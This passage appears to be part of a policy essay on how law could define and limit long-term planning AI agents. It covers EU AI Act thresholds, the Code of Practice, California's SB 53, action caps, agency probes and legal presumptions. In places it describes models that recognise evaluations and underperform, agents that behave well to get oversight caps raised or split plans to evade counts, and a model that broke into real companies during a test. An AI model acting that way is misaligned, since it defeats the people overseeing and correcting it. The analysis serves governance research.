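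Operations used to generate synthetic data count toward the threshold, so a developer can't entirely avoid it by training a network on the results of a search, as Ruoss and colleagues did with their chess network. If the developer of a general-purpose model used a planner to produce training data and then deleted the planner, the planner's operations would probably still count, but the total wouldn't show that a planner had performed them.

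The recital doesn't count the computation a model uses after deployment. A shop system could use a hundred times more inference-time computation to compare purchasing plans without moving its model closer to the threshold. This part of the Act also doesn't cover narrow systems. A stock-control program that gives up profit this year to earn more next year has a long objective horizon, but it isn't a general-purpose model.

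The Commission can also individually classify a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that meet the general test. The criteria are in Annex XIII of the Act. According to the recital, they include the training data, the number of users, the model's "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can access. Autonomy is the closest of these to planning, but it has no unit of measurement and is only one part of the overall assessment.

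Autonomy is also an awkward property to assign to a model, because much of it depends on the agent's scaffold. The same model could be highly autonomous in one product and barely autonomous in another, yet the Commission's decision would apply to the model itself.

### Long-horizon planning in the Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they meet their obligations by following the European Commission's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI). Signing is voluntary, but according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than developers who prove compliance in other ways. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models.

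An appendix to that chapter lists possible sources of systemic risk, divided into capabilities, propensities and affordances. Bengio and colleagues break down agency in a similar way. Several items correspond to things researchers have tried to measure. The Code doesn't prescribe any of the measures in the last column.

| Item in the Code | Type | A measure that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Operating autonomously | Capability | How long the system runs without human help |
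| "Long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" | Capability | Task time horizon, or how far ahead the system's written plans extend |
| Knowing whether it is being evaluated | Capability | How well it can tell records of tests from records of real use |
| "Goal-pursuing" | Propensity | How its behaviour changes when the goal loses its value |
| Level of human oversight | Affordance | Settings in the scaffold's code |

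The Code separates the ability to plan far ahead from the tendency to pursue goals. This is sensible, because a model can write a long-term plan without having a long-term goal. The 2024 definition requires both, and a link between them. A developer could follow every item on the Code's list without asking how far ahead the model's own goal lies, because "long-horizon planning" refers to what the model can do and "goal-pursuing" specifies no time horizon.

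The glossary defines neither phrase, though it describes some other terms in detail. For example, it describes one kind of attacker as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. The chapter also puts "goal-pursuing" in quotation marks, which suggests that the drafters weren't entirely comfortable with the term.

### Thresholds that developers write themselves

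The Code requires thresholds but lets developers choose them. It names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider. One is loss of control, which it describes as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". For each of the four risks, the developer must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities.

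A developer could define a tier for models that complete half of all tasks that take a skilled person a month. Another developer might base a tier on whether a model can copy itself to another computer. Both could be acceptable under the Code, but only the first involves task length. A tier based on goal-directedness alone would not be enough, because goal-directedness isn't a capability.

A developer can continue development after its model reaches a tier, but only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must explain how it uses the tiers to make that judgment, and it must include a safety margin. Otherwise, it must add safeguards or keep the model off the market, and then repeat the assessment. It also sends a report with its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This is very different from the ban on long-term planning agents that Cohen and colleagues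 proposed, because the developer both sets the limit and judges whether its model is safe.

The drafters did consider that a model might recognise a test. Their definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming. The safety margin has to allow for tests that fail to reveal everything a model can do. The glossary also suggests documenting how a test environment differs from the real world, to help show that the results carry over. These precautions are reasonable, but nobody knows how large a margin would be enough if a model recognised nearly every test.

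The report to the AI Office must contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model tries to lock out its owner in 2% of runs, the chance that five random runs include at least one attempt is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The developer must also provide any other runs that matter for understanding the risk, and the AI Office can ask for a larger sample, so the five runs are mostly a check on a developer who reports honestly.

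The report also describes the model's architecture and training method, but only at a high level. A developer could write that it used reinforcement learning on software tasks without giving the discount factor or the length of the rewarded episodes. An inspector who wanted to determine the objective horizon would need to request both, and could do so under the Commission's power to demand documents.

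Independent evaluators get somewhat better access than the public under the Code. They get both the most capable version of a model on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with the chains of thought of each where available. They could then search a shop system's written reasoning for plans about June. But the developer may provide this access through an ordinary API, which doesn't let evaluators read or change activations.

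### How the Commission treats agents

EU law has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that the term "AI agent" isn't legally defined and that people use it for different kinds of things. It reports broad agreement that an agent must be able to take in information from its environment and act on it. Unlike the description by Bengio and colleagues, this one doesn't include goals, and by itself it would fit a thermostat. The Commission adds that an agent typically contains at least a general-purpose model.

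It concludes that the existing definitions are sufficient, so an agent is subject to whatever rules apply to its model and to the system as a whole. It adds that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive when the Commission considers putting the model in the systemic-risk class. It calls these views "only preliminary".

*EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports a warning from the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky that the Act's definition of an AI system may not capture the autonomous actions of agents. The definition is about inferring outputs from inputs, but when a shop system acts for a year, most of what would worry its owner happens between the first input and the last output. The text still seems to me to cover the system's actions, because every order it places is an output and the definition explicitly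 includes decisions. That means the shop system counts as AI, but it doesn't determine whether anyone checks what the system is working towards.

In April 2026, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the AI Act covers agents mainly through its rules on general-purpose AI (Bertuzzi, *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*, 2026). The AI Office was still assessing the new risks.

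### What regulators do after an incident

The first serious use of the EU's new powers concerned incidents that had already happened. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which a Google Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies. The model found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test. Anthropic and OpenAI reported similar incidents. Soares writes that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend in such cases.

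*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If they are, inspectors may no longer be able to read a model's plans in its written reasoning.

An incident is a convenient trigger because a regulator can establish that a model broke into a company without deciding whether it planned to. But the regulator learns about the model only after the incident. That is acceptable if the company can repair the damage, but much less so if the model has permanently escaped human control. The Gemini case also shows that an incident may reveal little about a model's goals, because a model that mistakes a real company for part of a test could do this kind of damage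 while pursuing only its immediate task.

Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three organisations and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal. They object that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example about computation and test results. Claims about planning horizon would be even harder to verify, because there is no agreed result to check.

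### California's thresholds

The main term in California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is "frontier model". Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes this as a model that was trained on broad data with more than 10²⁶ operations, was designed for general output, and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The count explicitly includes operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As in the EU, an operation used to train a model to predict text counts the same as one used to reward it for a distant result.

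A second threshold is based on revenue. According to BillTrack50, a "large frontier developer" has annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including loss of control over a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state.

The California threshold is ten times the EU's. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities in the EU but isn't a frontier model in California. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations is above both thresholds, but a developer with revenue of $100 million wouldn't count as a large frontier developer, so California's law wouldn't require it to publish a framework. This would be true even if the developer had trained the model to run businesses over many years.

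The California Legislature knew that the revenue threshold and high computation threshold in *California SB 53* (2025) would leave out some dangerous models. One of the bill's findings is that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require additional legislation.

### What companies test for

Leading developers had already begun to write safety frameworks voluntarily before California required them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reports that company frameworks generally include tests of certain capabilities, on the view that these capabilities precede the risks. It adds that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers three kinds of threat: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and "advanced autonomous behavior".

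Only the last of these comes close to long-term planning, and it still describes what a model does. A system that runs a vending machine by a simple reordering rule can work autonomously for years while looking only a few days ahead. A model could also have a goal years in the future and show nothing unusual in any test of autonomy, either because it can't yet act on the goal or because it recognises the tests.

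Testing capabilities is still a reasonable place to start. A company and an outside evaluator can usually agree on whether a model completed a task, but it is harder for them to agree on whether it was pursuing a distant goal. The argument for restricting long-term planning agents also applies only to capable ones, so if a model can't do much harm, the company doesn't need to determine whether it has long-term goals. But when a model does well on the capability tests, evaluators can't tell from the results whether it is merely able to plan or has a long-term goal of its own.

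### Other countries

Outside the EU and the United States, governments have mostly relied on guidance. Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026) summarises a comparison of thirteen instruments by the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer. Most of those it lists are strategies, recommendations, executive orders or voluntary frameworks. It classes two as binding legislation, the AI Act and a Japanese law on promoting AI. Backer mainly discusses China's 2026 Implementation Opinions on intelligent agents.

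Backer describes agentic AI as capable of "sustained, multi-step, tool-using autonomous action". This description is closer to that of a long-term planning agent than the Commission's is, because it requires action over many steps. But it still includes a system that takes each step without regard to later ones.

He finds that the instruments share a vocabulary of autonomy, oversight, accountability and transparency, but that governments apply these words differently in practice. The EU is mainly concerned with fundamental rights, Singapore with the integrity of markets, and China with modernisation directed by the party and the state. If that is right, two governments could agree on the word "autonomy" and still test for it differently. An international limit on long-term planning agents, which the 2024 proposal would need to work abroad, would have the same problem because it would rely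 on a word that already has at least five meanings.

### The triggers side by side

The table gives the position in late November 2026.

| Instrument | Trigger | Unit | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, definition of an AI system | Inferring outputs from inputs, at any level of autonomy | None | In force |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Area of use, such as recruitment | None | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
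| AI Act, presumption for general-purpose models | Training computation | 10²⁵ operations | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| AI Act, individual decision | Overall assessment, including autonomy and tools | None | In force |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers based on capabilities | Each developer's choice | Voluntary |
| SB 53, frontier model | Training computation and generality | 10²⁶ operations | Signed into law in September 2025 |
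| SB 53, large frontier developer | Annual revenue | $500 million | Signed into law in September 2025 |
| Company frameworks | Tests of selected capabilities | Each company's choice | Company policy, which SB 53 requires large developers to publish |

The only triggers with a fixed numerical threshold are computation and revenue. Engineers and accountants can check both without running the model, so the model can't easily influence them.

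### Where EU law has room for a planning measure

The Commission could add a measure of planning without a new law. Article 51 requires it to adjust the computation threshold when necessary and to supplement the "benchmarks and indicators" that show high-impact capabilities. According to the recital, these should be strong predictors of a model's generality, capabilities and associated systemic risk.

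The task time horizon is the most obvious candidate because it measures capability, but the estimates would first have to become much more stable. A goal-directedness score would fit badly because it predicts neither generality nor capability. The objective horizon has the same problem, since both weak and strong systems can be trained to optimize for outcomes next year.

The Act also defines high-impact capabilities by comparison, as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Suppose the best models can complete tasks that take a person a week, and the Commission treats that as high-impact. If the best models can complete month-long tasks the following year, a model limited to week-long tasks no longer matches them, although it is as able to resist its owner as before. A prohibition of the kind Cohen and colleagues want would need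 a fixed limit based on what people can control.

None of this appears imminent. Uuk reports that members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed AI agents and AI companions as possible subjects for future advice at their meeting on 16 November 2026.

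## Why is it hard to write a definition that works as a rule?

The European Commission could add a measure of planning to the AI Act, but only in words that developers can follow and courts can apply. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) sets out six tests for a legal definition. Four come from legal principles in the EU and the United States, and two from good legislative practice. The table applies all six tests to the 2024 definition of a long-term planning agent, but leaves out the proposal's separate condition about capability.

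| Test | What it requires | How the 2024 definition does |
|---|---|---|
| Not too broad | It leaves out systems that need no regulation | Badly, since it covers a harmless program that plans stock a year ahead |
| Not too narrow | It includes every system that needs regulation | Uncertain, since "designed to" may exclude a network that learned to plan |
| Precise | One can tell clearly whether a case falls under it | Badly, since "long" has no number |
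| Understandable | People without expert knowledge can apply it, at least in principle | Fairly well, since most people know what a plan is |
| Practicable | Deciding a case takes little effort and only information that people usually have | Badly, since there is no agreed test |
| Flexible | It still works after technical progress | Well, since it names no technique |

These grades are debatable, as Schuett says of his own grades for definitions of AI, but a definition with a bad grade can cause legal problems. A law that is too broad may breach the EU's principle of proportionality, which forbids measures that go further than their objectives require. A vague law may be invalid in the United States, where the Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning. Vagueness is a bigger problem for a ban than for a duty to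 file reports, because a developer needs to know whether a system is legal before paying to train it.

Using a different word doesn't solve the problem. Schuett criticises definitions of AI that replace "intelligence" with "goal", which is just as hard to define. A rule about "agents" would cover almost the whole industry. According to *Agency in Humans and AI*, 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI surveyed said they were exploring or developing agents.

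Schuett advises defining the scope of a law by what causes the risk, which may be a technique, an application or a capability. Each is a poor guide by itself. For example, a rule that covered all reinforcement learning would include harmless game-playing systems. He therefore prefers to combine several elements, as the 2024 proposal does by requiring both planning and capability. Each added element excludes some harmless systems, but it also gives developers another way to avoid the rule.

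### What mistakes cost

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 systems, of which 20 are long-term planning agents. The test catches 18 of the 20 (90%) and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980 (5%). Although the test sounds accurate, only 18 of the 67 flagged systems, or 27%, are long-term planning agents.

| Version of the test | Real cases flagged | Harmless systems flagged | Share of flags that are right |
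|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Wrongly flags only 1% | 18 | 10 | about 65% |
| Applied only to the 100 most capable systems, which include all 20 real cases | 18 | 4 | 82% |

Checking capability first helps a lot because it removes most of the harmless systems before the less reliable test begins. The regulator still misses two real cases in all three versions.

A stricter test could catch more long-term planning agents. Suppose it catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 15% of other systems. It then finds one more long-term planning agent than the original test, but also stops 98 more harmless systems. That is worthwhile only if missing one such agent is at least 98 times as bad as wrongly stopping one harmless system. Cohen and colleagues would probably accept this trade-off because they think a missed agent could permanently escape human control, but the developers of the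 98 harmless systems probably would not.

All these rates are invented, and nobody can yet replace them with real ones. To measure how often a test is wrong, evaluators need systems that they already know are or are not long-term planning agents, just as doctors check a new test on patients whose illness they have confirmed another way. No such reference set exists for systems built from language models.

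### Training computation as a stand-in

The number of operations used in training has an obvious attraction for a legislator, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, explains in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* why it has worked fairly well. Most large language models share one basic architecture and differ mainly in size and in the amount of training data, so more computation has usually meant more ability. He cites a common estimate:

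$$\text{operations}\approx 6\times\text{parameters}\times\text{training tokens}$$

Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

A threshold also assumes that a small increase in training compute doesn't change the risk much. If experience shows that models trained with 10²⁴ operations carry very little risk, a regulator might therefore accept 10²⁵. Osogami finds this assumption reasonable for standard language models. It fails when a new technique produces the same ability with far less training, or when an agent's ability comes mostly from computation at inference time.

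One might therefore limit inference-time computation as well. Osogami gives four reasons why this would not be enough:

- Researchers know much less about how ability grows with inference-time computation, and the relationship varies with the task, the model and the search method.
- Many copies can work on one problem. If a single run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a dangerous loophole, 1,000 independent runs have a 63% chance that at least one finds it, even if every run stays within its limit.
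- It is unclear where a run begins and ends. An agent can store its results, and another agent can use them later without knowing how much computation produced them.
- An agent that keeps learning can work out a good sequence of steps by search and then train its own network to produce the sequence directly. The next time, it needs little computation.

The last reason applies to the shop system. If it searched through purchasing plans in January and trained itself on the best ones, measuring its computation in March would detect almost no search.

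Osogami would keep the training threshold as one part of a larger set of rules, and says that no better evaluation method currently exists for existential risk. In the 2024 proposal, the threshold can still serve as a rough proxy for capability, but not for planning.

### A cap on actions without human involvement

Osogami instead proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own, however its developer built it. He reasons that developers choose which actions an agent can take and can leave out any that are dangerous by themselves, such as launching a weapon, so the remaining danger comes from long combinations of ordinary actions. He would therefore raise the limit one action at a time, allowing T actions once there is enough evidence that sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk.

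He expresses the reasoning as a rule about distance. Let *g*(*z*) be the unknown risk of a sequence *z*, on a scale where zero or less is acceptable, and let *d* be the distance between two sequences. The assumption is that risk never changes faster than distance:

$$|g(z)-g(z')|\le d(z,z')$$

If a known sequence scores −1 or lower, every sequence within a distance of 1 scores at most 0 and is acceptable. When distance means the difference in length, a known sequence of 1,000 actions with such a score makes every sequence of 1,001 actions acceptable.

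The distance between any two sequences of 20 actions is zero, so the formula, taken literally, implies that they are equally risky, even if one restocks the shelves and the other ends with a new administrator's password. Osogami acknowledges that length is not a direct proxy for risk, but claims that longer sequences give an agent more dangerous possibilities, which is plausible. He mentions finer ways to compare sequences, but thinks length is easier for a regulator to use.

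The evidence is also harder to collect than it might seem from the rule. With only ten permitted actions, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 actions, so nobody can try them all. A regulator would have records only of the sequences that agents chose, and those records are least reassuring about the agents that the 2024 proposal concerns. An agent with a distant goal has a reason to behave well while the cap is low, because good behaviour raises the cap.

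Raising the cap would also be slow. If each extra action required a week of evidence, going from 20 to 1,000 actions would take almost 19 years. Osogami writes that the intention is to slow the growth of autonomy. A regulator could take bigger steps, but the evidence for each would then be weaker.

### One call or a thousand actions?

Suppose the shop system has a cap of 20 actions. It writes a short program that changes 1,000 prices and runs it with a single call.

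| What the rule counts | Count | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the program, say | 500 | No |
| Calls that the model makes to tools | 1 | Yes |
| Changes to the shop's prices | 1,000 | No |

Osogami would leave out tokens and count actions with tangible effects, such as calls to other software. That excludes the first row but doesn't settle the choice between the other two, because the call that starts the program and the changes the program makes both have effects outside the model. If the rule counts changes, it blocks a routine price update. If it counts the model's calls, the system could write a program that checks sales and reorders stock every day for a year, and the whole year would count as one action.

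Another part of his proposal implies a stricter answer. He argues that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its range of actions is so open that nobody can ensure each one is safe. A tool that runs any code probably makes that range too open. But eight of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues scored could run any code the application itself wrote, so this answer would prohibit a large share of today's agents.

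Handovers cause a similar problem. Suppose a buying agent takes 15 actions and passes its notes to a selling agent, which takes another 15. Neither exceeds the cap, though together they have taken 30 actions towards one goal. Osogami would link both agents' actions in an *action graph*, a diagram of which actions led to which, and apply the cap to the size of the whole graph. A central controller could keep the count. Without one, the agents would have to report their actions to each other.

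He admits he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. For instance, the shop's agent might cut its prices, a competitor's agent might respond, and a supplier's agent might then change its deliveries. Including all of this in one graph would soon put almost every agent in the market over its limit, but including none of it would let a developer split a plan between agents that communicate only through prices.

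Osogami suggests that developers or deployers file three things with a regulator: the actions an agent may take, the longest sequence of actions it may complete before a human steps in (including how they count actions), and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Different kinds of agents would have different limits. He expects companies to choose sensible definitions because they want useful agents, but the same motive would lead them to count a thousand operations as one action. It would be better for the regulator to define what counts as one action. The scaffold should also do the counting, because Osogami's suggestion that agents track their own actions relies on their honesty.

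The cap limits how much any agent can do alone, whatever its goals are, but it doesn't identify long-term planning agents. A calendar program would reach 20 orders and have to stop, while a far-sighted system could buy sunscreen in March and sell it in June with two actions. The cap is useful if nobody can determine an agent's goals, but it would be a separate safeguard, not a test for the 2024 ban.

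### Ceilings on agency

In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Seán Boddy and Joshua Joseph, two researchers at Harvard, try to measure agency along three dimensions that they want to keep separate from intelligence. *Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps its preferences from one task to the next. *Independent operation* is how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance. *Goal persistence* is how far it continues towards a goal when its first attempts fail.

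They propose to read each dimension from the network's activations with a probe and to adjust it with what they call an agency slider. The adjustment is

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha v$$

where *h* stands for the activations in a chosen layer, *v* is the direction that represents, say, persistence, and α is the size of the change. They would set the scale so that an α of 1 moves the probe's reading by one standard deviation on a fixed set of tasks. The method extends earlier work in which researchers read and changed a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status.

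A regulator could use such readings to set different limits for different uses. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure might need high persistence but little independence or rigidity, while a research assistant could have more independence. Insurers could charge more for agents with higher readings. Further development or deployment would be illegal above a hard ceiling.

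The proposal has three advantages. A developer whose system exceeds a limit could turn the slider down instead of scrapping the system. Boddy and Joseph also argue that a system's activations would be harder for it to fake than its answers. They would choose the layers by how much intervening on them changes behaviour, which guards against probes that read information the model never uses.

However, nobody has yet shown that the sliders work. Boddy and Joseph present them as a hypothesis, say that the approach needs validation across domains and kinds of agents, and don't claim that three dimensions are enough. They also expect a setting to mean the same thing in every model, but the units are standard deviations, whose size depends on how much the readings vary. If one model usually makes about three attempts before giving up and another makes about 30, moderate persistence for the second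 would be extreme for the first.

The three dimensions also leave out the planning horizon. A system that tries 50 ways to fix a printer is persistent, though its goal is only minutes away. A long-term planner that asks its owner for approval every day might score low on independence. A limit on rigidity could also do harm, because a system that refuses to falsify accounts, whatever its task, has rigid preferences that most owners would want.

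### Model, scaffold or deployment

Suppose three shops use the same model weights. The first shop's owner asks the model questions in a chat window. The second shop puts the model in a scaffold with a bank account and permanent notes, and runs it unsupervised for a year. The third uses the same scaffold but deletes the notes every night. Only the second shop gives the model both the means to act and a way to carry a plan from one day to the next. Whether the weights count as a long-term planning agent therefore depends on the setup they run in.

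Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, challenge the assumption, common in AI research, that agency belongs purely to an individual. Even more basic terms, such as "model" and "system", are hard to define in law. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed definitions from academic papers, standards and regulations, and found that the boundary between the two is often unclear. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. On this view, all three shops have the same model but different systems.

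The distinction between a model and an application built on it can decide who is responsible. In a Chinese case about an application called AlienChat, a court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed them rather than the developer of the underlying model because components of the application had led the model to produce the material.

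But a remedy for the system may leave the model unchanged. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the collection of personal data for training. The service returned after OpenAI gave users more information, but Sun and colleagues note that the data may already have been embedded in the model. Similarly, taking away the shop system's bank account wouldn't remove a long-term goal the model had learned in training.

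The definition also has to work at the time the rule applies. Cohen and colleagues want to stop developers from building these agents, so their rule has to apply during training, when there may be no scaffold or customer yet. An inspector has better evidence at deployment, because the tools, the memory and the length of unsupervised work are visible, but by then the developer has already built the model.

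One could make the model's developer responsible for the rewards and the length of the training episodes, the scaffold's builder for memory and tools, and the shop for how long the system runs alone. This works only if they share information. For example, the shop can't judge what a permanent notebook adds if it doesn't know that the model had practised running businesses for simulated years.

### What the developer meant and what the system does

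The words "designed to produce plans" seem to refer to the developer's purpose. If so, a developer could say it only wanted a good shopkeeper, even if the network has learned to plan.

Courts often deal with actors whose thoughts they can't observe. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes a 1954 case in which a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said it had been a joke. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Criminal courts also infer purpose from circumstances, and they hold companies responsible for intentions even though a company has no mind.

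Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways to apply this experience to AI. The law could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It could also ignore intention and require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program. They argue that legal rules sometimes depend on a person's actual thoughts because this protects human freedom, for instance by keeping people from censoring themselves, but that a program has no such freedom to protect.

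Their approach suggests a better reading of "designed to": a developer would count as having designed a system to plan if a reasonable developer would have expected the training to produce planning, whatever the actual developer intended. US tort law similarly treats someone who knows that a result is substantially certain as having intended it. Research on learned planning makes it harder for developers to plead ignorance. But a developer who can foresee that a network will plan may not be able to foresee how far ahead it will plan, or toward what goal.

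Gervais and Nay instead start from the system's behaviour. They list five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

- how far the system chose its own means
- whether it persisted towards a goal
- whether its designers made it invite trust
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- where the deployer used it

To test persistence, they asked an AI agent to set up a web server with a login and created problems along the way, such as damaging the server's configuration. In 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. With that few trials, the true rate of switching could still be as high as about 6%. The agent also faced only obstacles, not a rival goal like the one that caused drift in the simulated investment firm. The result is fair evidence of persistence on a short technical task, but it provides no information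 about goals months away.

Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the US firm Jones Walker, write that the factors are "not yet elements of a recognized legal test". They add that California already bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, connect the two approaches. They define intentionality as a profile of behaviour with five features (purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence) and argue that these features depend on design choices. If so, an inspector could use a system's behaviour as evidence of how it was designed. Temporal commitment is the feature closest to a long horizon, but it would need its own measurement.

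A ban cannot rely mainly on evidence of how a system behaves, because the system must exist and act before there is any such evidence. The 2024 proposal therefore needs evidence from the design stage, and the system's later behavior can only confirm or correct what the training records suggest.

### A line, a standard or a presumption

A legislator could draw a bright line, a fixed limit that leaves little room for judgement. A hypothetical rule might prohibit training with more than 10²⁶ operations if any rewarded episode covers more than 30 days of simulated time. A developer, or an inspector with the records, could check compliance in an afternoon. But a developer could avoid the rule just as quickly by splitting a year of simulated time into 29-day episodes and passing notes from each episode to the next.

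A broad standard would instead forbid developers to build a system that a reasonable expert would expect to pursue long-term goals against its owner's wishes. The 29-day trick wouldn't help developers evade this standard, because a court could look at the whole arrangement. But experts disagree even about whether the searchless chess network plans, so developers would have to guess how a court would decide. Schuett argues that vague language only leaves judges to produce clear criteria themselves. He concedes that this objection partly reflects tradition, since lawyers in common-law countries are more used to definitions that courts develop. But courts develop definitions by deciding disputes, and many disputes arise after harm has occurred.

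A rebuttable presumption lies between the two. The law sets a simple trigger, such as long rewarded episodes combined with high training computation, and treats every system that meets it as a long-term planning agent unless the developer proves otherwise. In the earlier example, the test flagged 18 real cases and 49 harmless systems. Suppose developers can clear 80% of the harmless systems but also 10% of the real cases. About 26 systems remain, of which about 16 (62%) are real cases. The number of missed agents rises from two to almost four.

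A presumption puts the burden of proof on the party that has the code, the training data and the weights. Gervais and Nay propose something similar for lawsuits: a court could draw conclusions against a company that controls a system but can't explain its behaviour. A presumption also lets the legislator choose a crude trigger without stopping every harmless system it catches.

Whether a definition works as a rule depends on what counts as proof that a system is not a long-term planning agent. Records of how the system was built and trained are better evidence than a clean behavioural test or a probe that found no plan. A developer could show that every reward came within an hour, that no outer selection process favoured longer-term results, and that the training data came from people and not from a planner. The maker of a simple stock program could show that it can act only by printing a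 list of orders.

The developer of a frontier model trained on long tasks has no comparable proof to offer, so for that developer the presumption would work as a ban. Cohen and colleagues would welcome this. The developer could challenge the law as disproportionate because it requires evidence nobody knows how to produce. A court would then have to weigh a definite loss to one company against a harm that may never happen, or may happen only once.
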